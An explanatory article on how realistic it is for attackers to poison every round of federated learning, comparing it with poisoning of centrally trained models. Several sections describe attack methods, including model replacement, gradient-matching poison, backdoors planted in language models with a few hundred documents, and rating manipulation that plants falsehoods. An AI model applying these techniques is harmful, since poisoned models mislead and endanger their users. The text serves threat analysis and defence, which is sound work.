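# Poisoning Federated Learning in Every Training Round: Whether an Attacker Can Do It and How Realistic the Threat Is

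## What does it mean to poison every round of federated learning?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. A keyboard app can learn to suggest the next word from what people type without the text leaving their phones, and a group of hospitals can train a model to read scans while each keeps its own patients' images. The participants, or clients, train copies of the model on their own data and send back only the resulting changes. A central server combines the changes, sends out the improved model and starts again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Variants of that algorithm were still among the most popular in practice when Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field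 in *Federated Learning in Practice*.

The server never sees the training data, so it cannot check them. A client can train on corrupted data or send back a false change, and the server will add the result to the shared model. Security researchers call this poisoning. Many study an attacker who does it in every round of training and adjusts the poison as the model develops, which is a strong assumption.

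### One round of federated averaging

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a typical round into five steps. First, the server selects the clients that will take part, called the cohort. Second, it sends them the current global model and a training program. Third, each client runs the program on its own data, which adjusts its copy of the model to fit that data better. The client's update is the difference between the adjusted model and the one it received. Fourth, the server combines the updates. Fifth, it applies the combined update to the global model. The next round begins with a new selection of clients.

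*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which an Android phone makes itself available for training only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network. If the server selects the phone, it downloads the model, computes an update from the examples the app has stored, and uploads the update. The server ignores late updates and abandons the round if too few arrive in time.

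Write $w_t$ for the global model at the start of round $t$ (in reality a list of many numbers). Number the clients in the cohort from 1 to $c$. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples and sends the update $\Delta_k$, and the whole cohort holds $N$ examples. Under the rule that Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) give in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, the server computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{N}\left(n_1 \Delta_1 + n_2 \Delta_2 + \dots + n_c \Delta_c\right)$$

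The factor $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. When it equals 1, the server adds the average update to the model, weighting each client by how much data it has.

In a simplified example, the model is a single number, currently 10, and ten clients hold equal amounts of data. Nine are honest and send updates of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. If the tenth client were also honest and sent 1.0, the model would move to 11. If its examples are mislabeled so that it sends −1 instead, the updates add up to 8 and average 0.8. The model then moves only to 10.8, so one poisoned client in ten reduces the round's progress by a fifth. The reduction can be larger when clients hold different amounts of data, because updates are weighted by the number of examples. If the poisoned client held 900 examples and the others 100 each, it would carry half the weight and the model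 would not move.

### Phones and institutions

Federated learning has two main settings. In cross-device federated learning, the clients are thousands to billions of consumer devices, and only a small fraction takes part in any one round. Avent and colleagues add that the server cannot address a particular device and that each round is usually assumed to draw a fresh sample. In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are roughly 2 to 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals. The server can identify each one, and they are almost always available and normally all take part in every round. A malicious hospital is therefore normally present throughout training, whereas a malicious phone has to wait to be selected, and the operator's rules affect how often that happens.

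### What a malicious client can do

The tenth client in the example ran the training software exactly as supplied, but on bad data. This is data poisoning, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as control over a subset of the training data, by inserting or modifying samples. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the update itself, so the update isn't limited to what training on the client's data would produce. This requires control of the client's software, or a fake client. According to *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a malicious participant can replace its update or change the local training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

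The extra freedom matters a good deal under plain averaging. Suppose the attacker wants to move the global model from 10 to 8, a change of −2. The server divides each client's update by ten, so the attacker multiplies the change by ten and sends −20. The average becomes (9 − 20)/10 = −1.1, and the model drops to 8.9. It misses 8 only because the honest clients' updates are still positive. Late in training, when honest updates have shrunk towards zero, the same method brings the model almost exactly to the target. Sun and colleagues base their attacks on this "model replacement", which has the general form $\beta(w^* - w_t)$, where $w^*$ is the model the attacker wants and $\beta$ is the boost that cancels the server's division.

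Every poisoned dataset leads to some update, so data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning. But Avent and colleagues point out that nobody had established which falsified updates an attacker could reproduce by poisoning data alone.

Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs, while a backdoor attack adds a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Sun and colleagues give the example of a text model that suggests one particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is" and otherwise works normally. They consider untargeted attacks easier to detect because overall performance falls. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) disagree in *Back to the Drawing Board*, at least for small losses, because an operator who has never seen the unpoisoned model can't know that it would have been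 a few points better.

### Three ways to combine the updates

The server combines updates using a formula called the aggregation rule. The simplest rule is plain averaging, which puts no limit on one client's influence, as in the −20 example.

Norm bounding sets a limit on length. The server picks a threshold $\tau$ and shrinks any longer update to that length before averaging:

$$\Delta_k \;\rightarrow\; \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right)$$

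Here $\lVert \Delta_k \rVert$ is the Euclidean length of the update, which for a single number is its absolute value. Shrinking an update doesn't change its direction, so a poisoned update still moves the model the wrong way, but less far. The same clipping is part of training with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits what a model can reveal about any one person, so an operator may already clip updates for reasons unrelated to attackers.

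Multi-Krum discards some of the updates the server receives. It grew out of Krum, a rule from *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) ("Byzantine" is a distributed-computing term for participants that may behave in any way). The server assumes that $f$ of the $n$ updates are malicious and scores each update by its average squared distance to the $n - f$ nearest updates, counting itself. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) defines Multi-Krum as averaging the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, with Krum as the case $m = 1$. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a variant that picks updates one at a time, running Krum again on those that remain. The idea in both versions is that honest updates lie near one another, so a malicious update can be selected only if it lies near them too, where it does less harm.

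The table gives the combined update in the ten-client example under each rule, with $\tau = 1.5$, $f = 1$ and $m = 9$. Without the attacker, the combined update would be 1.0.

| The tenth client sends | Plain average | Norm bounding | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (poisoned data) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| −20 (falsified to replace the model) | −1.10 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 (falsified to blend in) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

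Norm bounding leaves the −1 unchanged because it is no larger in magnitude than an honest update, but it cuts the −20 down to −1.5. Multi-Krum discards both. In the last row, the attacker's update of 0.8 sits inside the honest cluster, and the honest client that sent 1.2 gets the highest score. Multi-Krum drops that client, keeps the attacker, and does slightly worse than plain averaging. The harm is tiny because the honest clients in this example nearly agree. Real clients often don't, since one person's typing or one hospital's patients can differ a lot from another's, and a wider spread of honest updates lets the attacker send a more harmful update without standing out.

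Multi-Krum also requires the server to compare individual updates. Many designs deliberately prevent this with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates.

### Presence, revision and fitting

"Poisoning every round" can mean at least three things. The weakest is presence, meaning that some poisoned data or a falsified update enters every round. Revision means that the attacker can change the poison between rounds. Fitting means that the attacker can shape the poison to the current global model, which requires seeing that model, or a recent enough copy, in time to act on it.

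An attacker can poison round after round without changing the poisoned data. For example, someone might spend one evening typing misleading sentences into a phone keyboard, and the app would save them as training examples. In the design that Bonawitz and colleagues describe, the phone uses its saved examples each time the server selects it, so the same sentences go into every round the phone joins until the app deletes them. Bonawitz and colleagues recommend that apps delete old examples after a set time. Similarly, a hospital that mislabels one batch of scans before training starts uses those scans in every round, because it takes part in all of them.

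The single-number model can illustrate the effect of such untouched data over time. In this example, local training moves the model halfway towards the value that best fits a client's data. That value is 12 on average for the honest data and 8 for the poisoned data, so when the model is at 10, the average honest update is +1 and the poisoned update is −1, as before. All ten clients take part in every round, and the server uses plain averaging.

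| Round | Model at start | Average honest update | Poisoned client's update | Model at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 10.8 | +0.6 | −1.4 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 11.2 | +0.4 | −1.6 | 11.4 |

The model eventually settles at 11.6 instead of the correct value, 12. The poisoned data stayed the same after the start, but the poisoned update grew during training because the client recomputes it from each new model.

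*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer Google system that makes the separation stricter. Phones encrypt their training examples and upload them once. The training rounds then run on servers, inside trusted execution environments, which are isolated hardware that hides the data from the machine's operator and proves which program is running. One upload can serve several rounds, and the server collects all the uploads before training begins, so a phone's owner cannot change them between rounds.

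Fitting the poison to the current model requires more of the attacker, because the model-replacement update contains $w_t$ and so cannot be worked out in advance. When the model was at 10, the correct update was −20. At 11.4 it is −34, and sending the old −20 would bring the model down to about 9.7 instead of about 8.3. The update of 0.8 that got past Multi-Krum also stops working, because by the time the model reaches 11.4 the honest updates lie between 0.1 and 0.5, and 0.8 stands out. To blend in again, the attacker must also guess what honest clients will send, for instance by training on clean data of its own. An attacker can still revise the poison without fitting it, as the person with the keyboard does by typing new sentences every week without ever seeing the model in training.

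Poisoning is usually called static if the data is prepared once before training and never changed, and adaptive if the data or updates are remade during training to fit the current model. Some papers use "offline" and "online" instead, but they don't agree on what "online" means. For Shejwalkar and colleagues, an online attacker poisons "repeatedly and adaptively", which includes all three powers. *FLAegis* (2025), which proposes a defence, uses "online" for attacks launched in every training round. That definition requires only presence, so mislabelled scans would meet it. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, lists data poisoning as "continuous". Avent and colleagues were more careful in 2019 and listed separately how often an attacker takes part, whether it can adapt and whether it can inspect the model.

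An attacker can also have revision and fitting without presence. In *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), which studies models that keep adjusting to each user after deployment, the attacker sees the global model in every round and can inject new poison into its own data, but it takes part only when the server samples it.

The attacker's share of each cohort also matters. If the attacker controls 10 of 1,000 clients and the server draws 50 at random, the average share is 1%, but about 60% of rounds will contain no compromised client. In most of the others, a single compromised client will make up 2% of the cohort. One malicious hospital among ten has a 10% share in every round, without depending on chance. Sun and colleagues model the random draw and also a simpler attack in which one malicious client participates at fixed intervals. An experimenter who sets that interval to one round is assuming the attacker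 is always present, and still has to explain how a real attacker would achieve this.

Which of these powers does a person typing nonsense into a keyboard have, or an intruder who has taken over a phone's software, or a dishonest member of a hospital network? And does an attacker who has all of them, while controlling a plausible share of the clients, do much more damage than one who only poisons the training data?

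## Why is this harder when one party holds all the training data?

A company that trains a model centrally first gathers the data in one place. It scrapes web pages, buys datasets or exports records from its own products, filters out duplicates and junk, and freezes what is left before training begins. The training software shuffles the examples and splits them into batches, often of a few hundred or a few thousand. For each batch, it computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the model's error on those examples fastest, and moves the weights a short step in the opposite direction. It may go through the whole dataset many times, and each full pass is called an epoch.

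When one party holds all the training data, a training step on one batch corresponds to a round of federated learning. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) describes both kinds of training in one framework, where the main difference is whether the trainer or the participants compute the gradients.

An outsider can poison centralised training by leaving bad examples where the company training the model will collect them. After that, the outsider has no part in the process and doesn't learn whether the company filtered out the examples, which batches they ended up in, or what the model's weights were when it trained on them.

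### How often a batch contains poison

If an attacker has poisoned a share $p$ of the frozen examples and each batch holds $B$ examples, the chance that a batch contains any poison is $1-(1-p)^B$. With 1% of the examples poisoned and 256 in each batch, a batch contains 2.56 poisoned examples on average. The chance that it contains none is $0.99^{256}$, or about 7.6%, so more than nine in ten training steps include some poison.

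| Share of data poisoned | Batches of 256 with some poison | Batches of 1,024 with some poison |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 2.5% | 10% |

In the earlier example, the attacker also had a 1% share, with 10 compromised clients among 1,000. Only about 40% of rounds included one of them, because 50 draws are less likely than 256 to include a rare item. A modest amount of poison in a frozen dataset can appear in most training steps without further effort, so how often it appears isn't what makes the outsider's attack harder.

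The outsider can't control which training steps include the poison, because the data is shuffled, and can't respond to the model as it changes. How much does this weaken the attack?

### What poison prepared in advance can do

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack for someone in nearly this position. The attacker knows the model's architecture but not its starting weights, its batches or the random crops and flips that the trainer applies to the images. The attacker wants the finished model to misclassify one particular image. The paper's example is a scanner that passes one particular piece of luggage as safe.

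If the attacker could add a picture of an otter to the dataset with the label "dog", every step on that picture would push the weights towards the mistake. A human checker would notice the label, though. Geiping and colleagues instead make faint changes to real pictures of dogs, which keep their correct labels, so that training on them pushes the weights in the same direction as the mislabelled otter would. Write $g_{\text{target}}$ for the gradient that the mislabelled otter would produce and $g_{\text{poison}}$ for the average gradient of the altered dogs. The attacker adjusts the dog pictures to minimise

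$$1 - \frac{g_{\text{target}} \cdot g_{\text{poison}}}{\lVert g_{\text{target}} \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{poison}} \rVert}$$

This is zero when the two gradients point the same way. Both gradients depend on the current weights, so ideally the attacker would fit the pictures to keep them aligned at every step of the victim's training. Geiping and colleagues instead train a clean model of their own and align the gradients only at its weights. They also apply random crops and flips while adjusting the pictures, so that the poison still works after the trainer does the same. They start over several times and keep the best result.

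The attack worked on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Altering 0.1% of the training images, with no pixel value changed by more than about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, was enough to make a standard network misclassify the chosen picture. At that rate, with batches of 256 images, more than three quarters of the training steps would use no altered images.

Lowering the whole model's accuracy is harder. Bouaziz and colleagues note that earlier data poisoning attacks, which prepared the poison once, had only slightly reduced the overall performance of neural networks. Their own attack reduces it to the level of guessing, but it remakes the poison at every step and requires the model's current weights.

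Experiments on language models give better evidence on timing. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, then contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The backdoor counted as working if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

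For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues also tested Pythia, an open family of language models, whose batches hold about 2.1 million tokens (pieces of words). At that batch size, the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion tokens would take about 124,000 steps, and the poison would appear in roughly one step in 500. A backdoor of this kind therefore needs poison in only a small fraction of rounds.

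In the Pythia tests, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed training halfway through the original run and poisoned every batch, every second batch or every fifth, at a density of 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch. At a given density, how well the model learned the backdoor depended on the total number of poisoned examples it had seen, regardless of the gaps between poisoned batches. At higher densities, the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of separate training steps containing poison also matters, which would give a small advantage to an attacker who appears in many rounds. They expect this effect only at densities far above those of a realistic attack.

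They also gave the model ten fully poisoned batches at three points in training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 steps. With the step size held constant, the backdoor took hold after about four batches each time.

Position mattered more in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The poison taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that came with a trigger. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start, the clean examples that followed mostly erased the backdoor. Putting it all at the end worked with at least 100 poisoned examples, unless the step size had shrunk towards zero by then. Spreading the poison at random worked best. An attacker can't choose the order when the trainer shuffles the data, but shuffling spreads the poison at random anyway.

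There are two important limits. First, the backdoors faded with later training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and fine-tuning the model to answer German questions in English almost eliminated it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites Souly and colleagues as showing that such backdoors survive later training, but their own paper reports that theirs did not. An attacker who keeps taking part in training might be able to renew a weakened backdoor, but one whose poison is all in the frozen dataset can't. Second, the behaviour was simple. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that writing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than leading ones. Making a model steal data, or backdooring a leading model, may take more than 250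 documents.

### Retraining on new data

All of this assumes that the trainer freezes the data once, but many companies retrain at regular intervals. A news site that sorts headlines by topic might train a new classifier every month on what it has published so far. Each run still uses a frozen dataset, but it works like a very slow round of federated learning, because between runs an attacker can watch how the current classifier behaves and write new poison for the next run.

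Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, propose measuring such attacks in time instead of in poisoned examples, because someone who can post one bad example can often post a thousand. Their two measures are earliness, the time from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection, and duration, the time from the first poisoned example to the last. If poison arrives from March to May and collection ends in December, the earliness is 10 months and the duration is 3, counting the months at both ends. They assume that the attacker can't backdate anything, which is reasonable where the site itself records when an item arrived.

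Wang and Feizi's defence trains a separate small classifier on each month's headlines and takes a majority vote of the latest 24. If 20 of them label a headline "politics" and 4 label it "world news", an attacker who was active for seven months can't change the result, however many thousands of headlines they posted. They can have corrupted at most seven classifiers, which at worst makes the vote 13 to 11. An eighth month could produce a tie. Wang and Feizi tested the defence on 71 months of HuffPost headlines. For a sizeable share of them, even an attack lasting six to nine months could not have changed the prediction. Voting reduced accuracy only slightly, although the classifier was right only about 54% of the time without it.

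Developers of large language models work on a longer cycle. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the usual model as a static artifact that gains nothing from its interactions after release. But the developer's next model may be trained on a newer crawl of the web, and a poisoned page can stay online between crawls or change. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That text would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset, which is more than a thousand times the share that was enough for the gibberish backdoor in the 13-billion-parameter model. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Graf and colleagues have since found that poisoned content can get into realistic crawling pipelines.

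### Learning from users

Chatbots often let people rate answers with a thumbs up or down, and a developer can train on the ratings. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that one user without special access can use these ratings to change the model for everybody. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The attacker writes prompts that sometimes lead the model to state a chosen falsehood, then upvotes the answers that contain it and downvotes the others. When the developer next trains on the ratings, the falsehood becomes more likely in other people's conversations. Hillel and colleagues used this method to plant made-up facts and false financial news and to make the model write less secure code.

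An attacker who rates a model's answers never sees its weights but can still fit the poison to the model fairly well, because the model writes the answers that become the poison. After each update, the attacker can rate the new answers. But the developer decides which ratings to use and when, so the attacker can't be sure of influencing every training round. Outside workers who write or grade examples for a developer have similar opportunities.

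Some systems go further and update continuously as data arrive. Recommendation systems are a familiar example. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a system for language-model agents that stores their interactions during use and trains the model on those interactions in the background.

Order matters in a stream because later examples can undo the effect of earlier ones. A variation on the earlier single-number model takes one example at a time and moves halfway towards it. The honest examples all equal 12, the model has settled at 12, and the attacker can insert a single 8. If the 8 is the last example before the model goes into use, the model ends at 10. If ten honest examples follow the 8, the error halves ten times and the model ends at 11.998.

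*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) examines this choice of position using simple linear classifiers and streams of 400 examples. When only the final classifier mattered, the best places for poison were near the end if the step size stayed constant or shrank slowly, as in the example above, and at the start if it shrank quickly, because the last examples then hardly moved the classifier. On real data, attacks that took the order into account did more damage than an attack that prepared its poison as if for an ordinary dataset and inserted it at random positions.

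The attacker in those experiments knew the whole data stream in advance, which no real attacker would. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) instead studied an attacker who can alter only the current example and knows nothing about later ones. The attacks still came close to the best possible.

*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives an idea of how much an attacker gains by fitting the poison to the model's current weights. Training an image classifier with 83.4% accuracy on one batch of poisoned images lowered its accuracy by about 3 percentage points. In the stronger version, the attacker first feeds in a series of slightly altered batches, each computed from the current weights. These batches make the model more and more sensitive to one later batch while keeping its accuracy close to normal, so that nobody monitoring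 the accuracy stops the training. A single training step on that later batch then lowered accuracy by about 11 points.

That is a large gain, but the attacker had altered every image in every batch of the series. When Pang and colleagues limited the attacker to altering a tenth of each batch, the drop was about 6 points. They also report a much larger drop, from 82% to 28% in one step, but this was in a simulation of federated learning where the attacker alters gradients instead of images. That result therefore doesn't show what poisoned data can do to a central trainer.

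Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an early public case of users spoiling a system that was supposed to learn from them. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and shut it down 16 hours later, after it started posting offensive messages. In an apology quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), Microsoft vice-president Peter Lee wrote that the company had expected Tay to improve through interaction, and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". Lee did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a common belief that users told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it learned the phrases as well as echoing them. If it only echoed them, the users did not poison its training. They could read Tay's replies and change their messages within minutes, but it is not publicly known whether any of those messages affected the model's weights.

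### Changing the order of the data

Unlike the attackers discussed so far, who supply data from outside, an intruder in the trainer's own systems can do damage without adding or altering any examples. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) consider malicious code in the operating system, the disk, the storage software or the program that picks examples at random. During the first epoch, the code passes the data through unchanged, keeps track of the examples and trains a small model on the same batches. After that, it ranks the examples by how badly the small model does on them and uses the ranking to reorder them.

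Shumailov and colleagues tested this on an image classifier that normally reached 90.5% accuracy. When the code regrouped the images into different batches, for instance from easiest to hardest, the best accuracy fell to between 26% and 31%. The classifier reached that level only in the first epoch, before the reordering began, and afterwards it did little better than guessing. Reordering whole batches without changing their contents lowered accuracy by only 11 to 12 points, and it made almost no difference on a dataset of news articles.

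An attacker could also plant a backdoor using only clean images. The attack code computes the gradient that a batch of images with the trigger would produce, then searches the real data for ordinary images that together produce a similar one. With a flag-like pattern over the whole picture as the trigger, the backdoor worked on 91% of test images if the attacker could see the weights and 68% if they relied on a stand-in model. Training on images that actually contained the trigger raised the success rate to over 99%. A second trigger, made of nine white lines, worked on only 34% of test images with access to the weights and 18% with a stand-in model.

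This intruder can act on every batch, change tactics between batches and respond to the model, so all three powers are possible in centralised training. But someone who can reorder all of a company's training data is more like an attacker who controls the server in federated learning than one who controls a client. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to prove where the randomness in their batches came from.

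| How the trainer uses data | Is poison present in each round? | Can the attacker revise it? | Can the attacker fit it to the current model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frozen dataset | In many batches, at random | No | Only by guessing from a stand-in |
| Regular retraining or new crawls | In each run, while it stays in the data | Between runs | To the released version, usually from its outputs |
| User ratings | Whenever the trainer uses the attacker's ratings | Between updates | Partly, through the rated answers |
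| Continuous updates from a stream | Whenever the attacker's data arrive | Yes | With the weights or a good stand-in |
| An intruder controls the data order | In every batch | Yes | Yes, more precisely with the weights |

Ordinary federated learning differs most in the last column. Anyone who controls a selected client's software receives the current weights as part of normal operation. Pang and colleagues had to assume that access, and Geiping and colleagues used a guess at the weights instead. Google's newer design, with its one-time uploads, removes that access and leaves a phone's owner in much the same position as the outsider with a frozen dataset.

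## How often can a compromised phone take part?

A phone that holds poisoned data affects the model only in the rounds it joins, and its owner doesn't choose those rounds. In the systems that Google, Apple and Meta have described, participation depends on what the phone is doing, random selection and required waiting periods, so a single compromised phone rarely takes part. A large enough group of compromised phones can still be present in every round, and published figures for Gboard, Google's keyboard app, can be used to estimate how large it must be.

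### Selection in Google's earlier system

In the system that Bonawitz and colleagues describe, a phone that is idle, charging and on an unmetered network contacts the server from time to time to report that it is available to train. Tens of thousands of phones may do this in the same period, and in 2019 the server usually needed a few hundred of them. It chooses them by reservoir sampling, which gives every phone that connects the same chance, even though the server doesn't know in advance how many will connect. The server fills its $n$ places with the first $n$ phones to connect. After that, the $k$-th phone to connect gets a place with probability $n/k$, replacing a random one of those already chosen.

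When the server turns a phone away, or a phone finishes a round, the server suggests a time for it to reconnect. Google calls this pace steering. With a large population, the server randomizes the suggested times so that the phones don't all connect at once, and adjusts them for the time of day. Phones are mostly idle and charging at night, and Bonawitz and colleagues saw four times as many taking part at the busiest hour as at the quietest in a mainly American population.

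In a typical round, 6% to 10% of the chosen phones dropped out. To allow for dropouts and avoid waiting for the slowest phones, the server invited 30% more phones than it needed and ignored those that reported too late. This slightly favours phones that answer quickly. If the server uses 100 of every 130 phones it invites, a phone that always answers in time contributes up to 1.3 times as often as the average invited phone.

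Google later added a waiting period to protect privacy. Some forms of differential privacy give a stronger guarantee when every round uses a uniform random sample of clients, but Google can't ensure this because phones are available at different times. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, used a training method that doesn't need uniform sampling. Its privacy guarantee depends instead on the participation cap, which is the largest number of rounds one device can join, and the minimum separation, which is the smallest number of rounds between two participations of the same device.

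To control both, they put a timer on each phone. After taking part, a phone can't offer to train again until its timer runs out, which took two to six days for the models they report. The number of rounds that pass in that time depends on how fast training runs. For the Spanish model, an earlier timer of 24 hours produced a minimum separation of 313 rounds, and a timer of 144 hours raised it to 526. The highest possible separation was about 647 rounds, because at 6,500 phones per round, all of the estimated 4.21 million phones would have taken part by then.

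### How many phones does it take to be in every round?

Daly and colleagues (2026) give detailed figures for a Japanese language model that Google trained on the earlier system. Training took 38 days and 3,000 rounds, with a cohort of 6,500 phones. During that time, 35.5 million different phones were available to Google's servers at least once, and 8.5 million of them contributed.

If all 35.5 million phones were equally likely to be among the 6,500 selected in each round, a phone's chance of selection was about 1 in 5,460 per round. Over 3,000 rounds, it would take part about 0.55 times on average, with about a 58% chance of never taking part. Someone who typed misleading sentences into one phone would therefore more likely than not have had no effect.

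For a group of phones, let $N$ be the number of available devices, $m$ the number the attacker controls and $n$ the size of the cohort. The chance that a round includes at least one compromised device is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-m}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} \;\approx\; 1 - e^{-mn/N}$$

The fraction on the left is the number of possible cohorts with no compromised device divided by the total number of possible cohorts. This is the hypergeometric formula for drawing without replacement. The approximation on the right is very close when the cohort and the compromised group are both small parts of the population. It depends only on $mn/N$, the average number of compromised devices per cohort.

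With about 5,460 compromised phones, an average of one takes part in each round. But because phones are selected at random, some rounds include several and others none. Only 63% of rounds include at least one, so the attacker misses about 1,100 of the 3,000 rounds.

Taking part in every round is a much stricter requirement. For a 95% chance of being in all 3,000 rounds, the attacker's chance of missing any given round must be about 1 in 58,500. That means $e^{-mn/N} = 1/58{,}500$, so the average cohort must include about 11 compromised phones. The attacker needs about 60,000 phones, or 0.17% of the population.

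If the attacker controls 0.1% of the phones, or 35,500, an average cohort of 6,500 includes 6.5 of them. At least one compromised phone takes part in all but four or five rounds of the run, but together these phones supply only 0.1% of the updates.

Many experiments use much smaller cohorts, which are less likely to include a compromised phone. The next table keeps the compromised fraction at 0.1% and varies the cohort size. The last column gives the fraction an attacker would need to compromise for a 95% chance of taking part in all 3,000 rounds.

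| Cohort | Average number of attackers at 0.1% | Rounds with at least one | Fraction needed for every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 5% | 20% |
| 300 | 0.3 | 26% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 1.1% |
| 6,500 | 6.5 | 99.85% | 0.17% |

If an attacker controls 0.1% of the phones and each cohort has 50, the attacker is absent from about 19 out of 20 rounds, but one compromised phone makes up 2% of the cohort when it is selected. In a cohort of 6,500, the attacker is almost always present, and its share stays close to 0.1%. Large cohorts therefore make it easier for an attacker to take part in every round, but they don't increase its share of the updates. An experiment that puts one compromised phone in every cohort of 50 gives the attacker 2% of the cohort in every round, which is 20 times its share of the population in this example.

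In a smaller population, the attacker needs fewer phones but about the same fraction of them. Xu and colleagues estimate that the population for European Portuguese was about 830,000 phones, and the next-word model for it took 530 rounds to train. With the same cohort of 6,500 phones per round, an attacker with about 1,200 compromised phones would have had a 95% chance of having at least one in every round. That is 0.14% of the population, which is close to the fraction for Japanese but requires 50 times fewer phones.

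A group like this can also follow the model as it changes. Each compromised phone is absent for hundreds of rounds at a time, but some member receives the current global model in almost every round and could pass it to the others. If the attacker controls the phones' software, the group can have presence, revision and fitting even though no single phone does.

### Phones that are always available

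In practice, some phones are selected more often than others. *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2025) lists battery level, usage habits and network conditions among the reasons, and notes that even the server often has no information about how they affect availability. In the Japanese run, phones that were available more often, or at unpopular times, were more likely to take part.

The figures from that run give some idea of how strong the effect was. Its 3,000 cohorts of 6,500 phones had 19.5 million places. If the server had filled them uniformly at random from 35.5 million phones, about 15 million different phones would have contributed, most of them once. Instead, 8.5 million phones filled those places, and each took part in 2.3 rounds on average.

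Some of that difference may arise because many available phones had no suitable data. When Daly and colleagues trained a Japanese model on the newer system, this was true of the vast majority of the available phones that didn't contribute. If the same was true of the earlier run, the real pool was smaller than 35.5 million. The newer system collected 17.8 million uploads. Uniform selection from a pool of 17.8 million phones would have reached nearly 12 million of them, still well above 8.5 million. Unequal availability probably explains much of the gap, but not all of it. With the smaller pool, an attacker would need about 30,000 phones instead of 60,000 to be in every round, which is still 0.17% of the pool.

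An attacker can keep its phones available at all times by leaving them plugged in, idle and on Wi-Fi, but the timer limits how much this helps. For five of the next-word models that Xu and colleagues trained, the table compares the participation cap with the number of rounds a phone could expect to join if selection were uniform. The last column is calculated from their population estimates and a cohort of 6,500.

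| Gboard model | Rounds | Estimated population | Timer | Minimum separation | Participation cap | Expected under uniform selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 530 | 0.83 million | 48 hours | 54 | 8 | 4.2 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 1,900 | 4.21 million | 144 hours | 526 | 3 | 2.9 |
| English (India) | 1,290 | 7.72 million | 96 hours | 170 | 6 | 1.1 |
| English (US) | 2,800 | 13 million | 48 hours | 371 | 7 | 1.4 |
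| Portuguese (Brazil) | 3,600 | 16.6 million | 144 hours | 909 | 3 | 1.4 |

For the Spanish model, a phone that was always available could join hardly more rounds than the average phone, because the timer was close to the longest that the population allowed. In India, it could join up to five or six times as many as the average phone. The population estimates are rough. *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of available phones at about 13 million for US English and 8 million for Indian English, and explains that Google doesn't know the exact number because it doesn't track devices.

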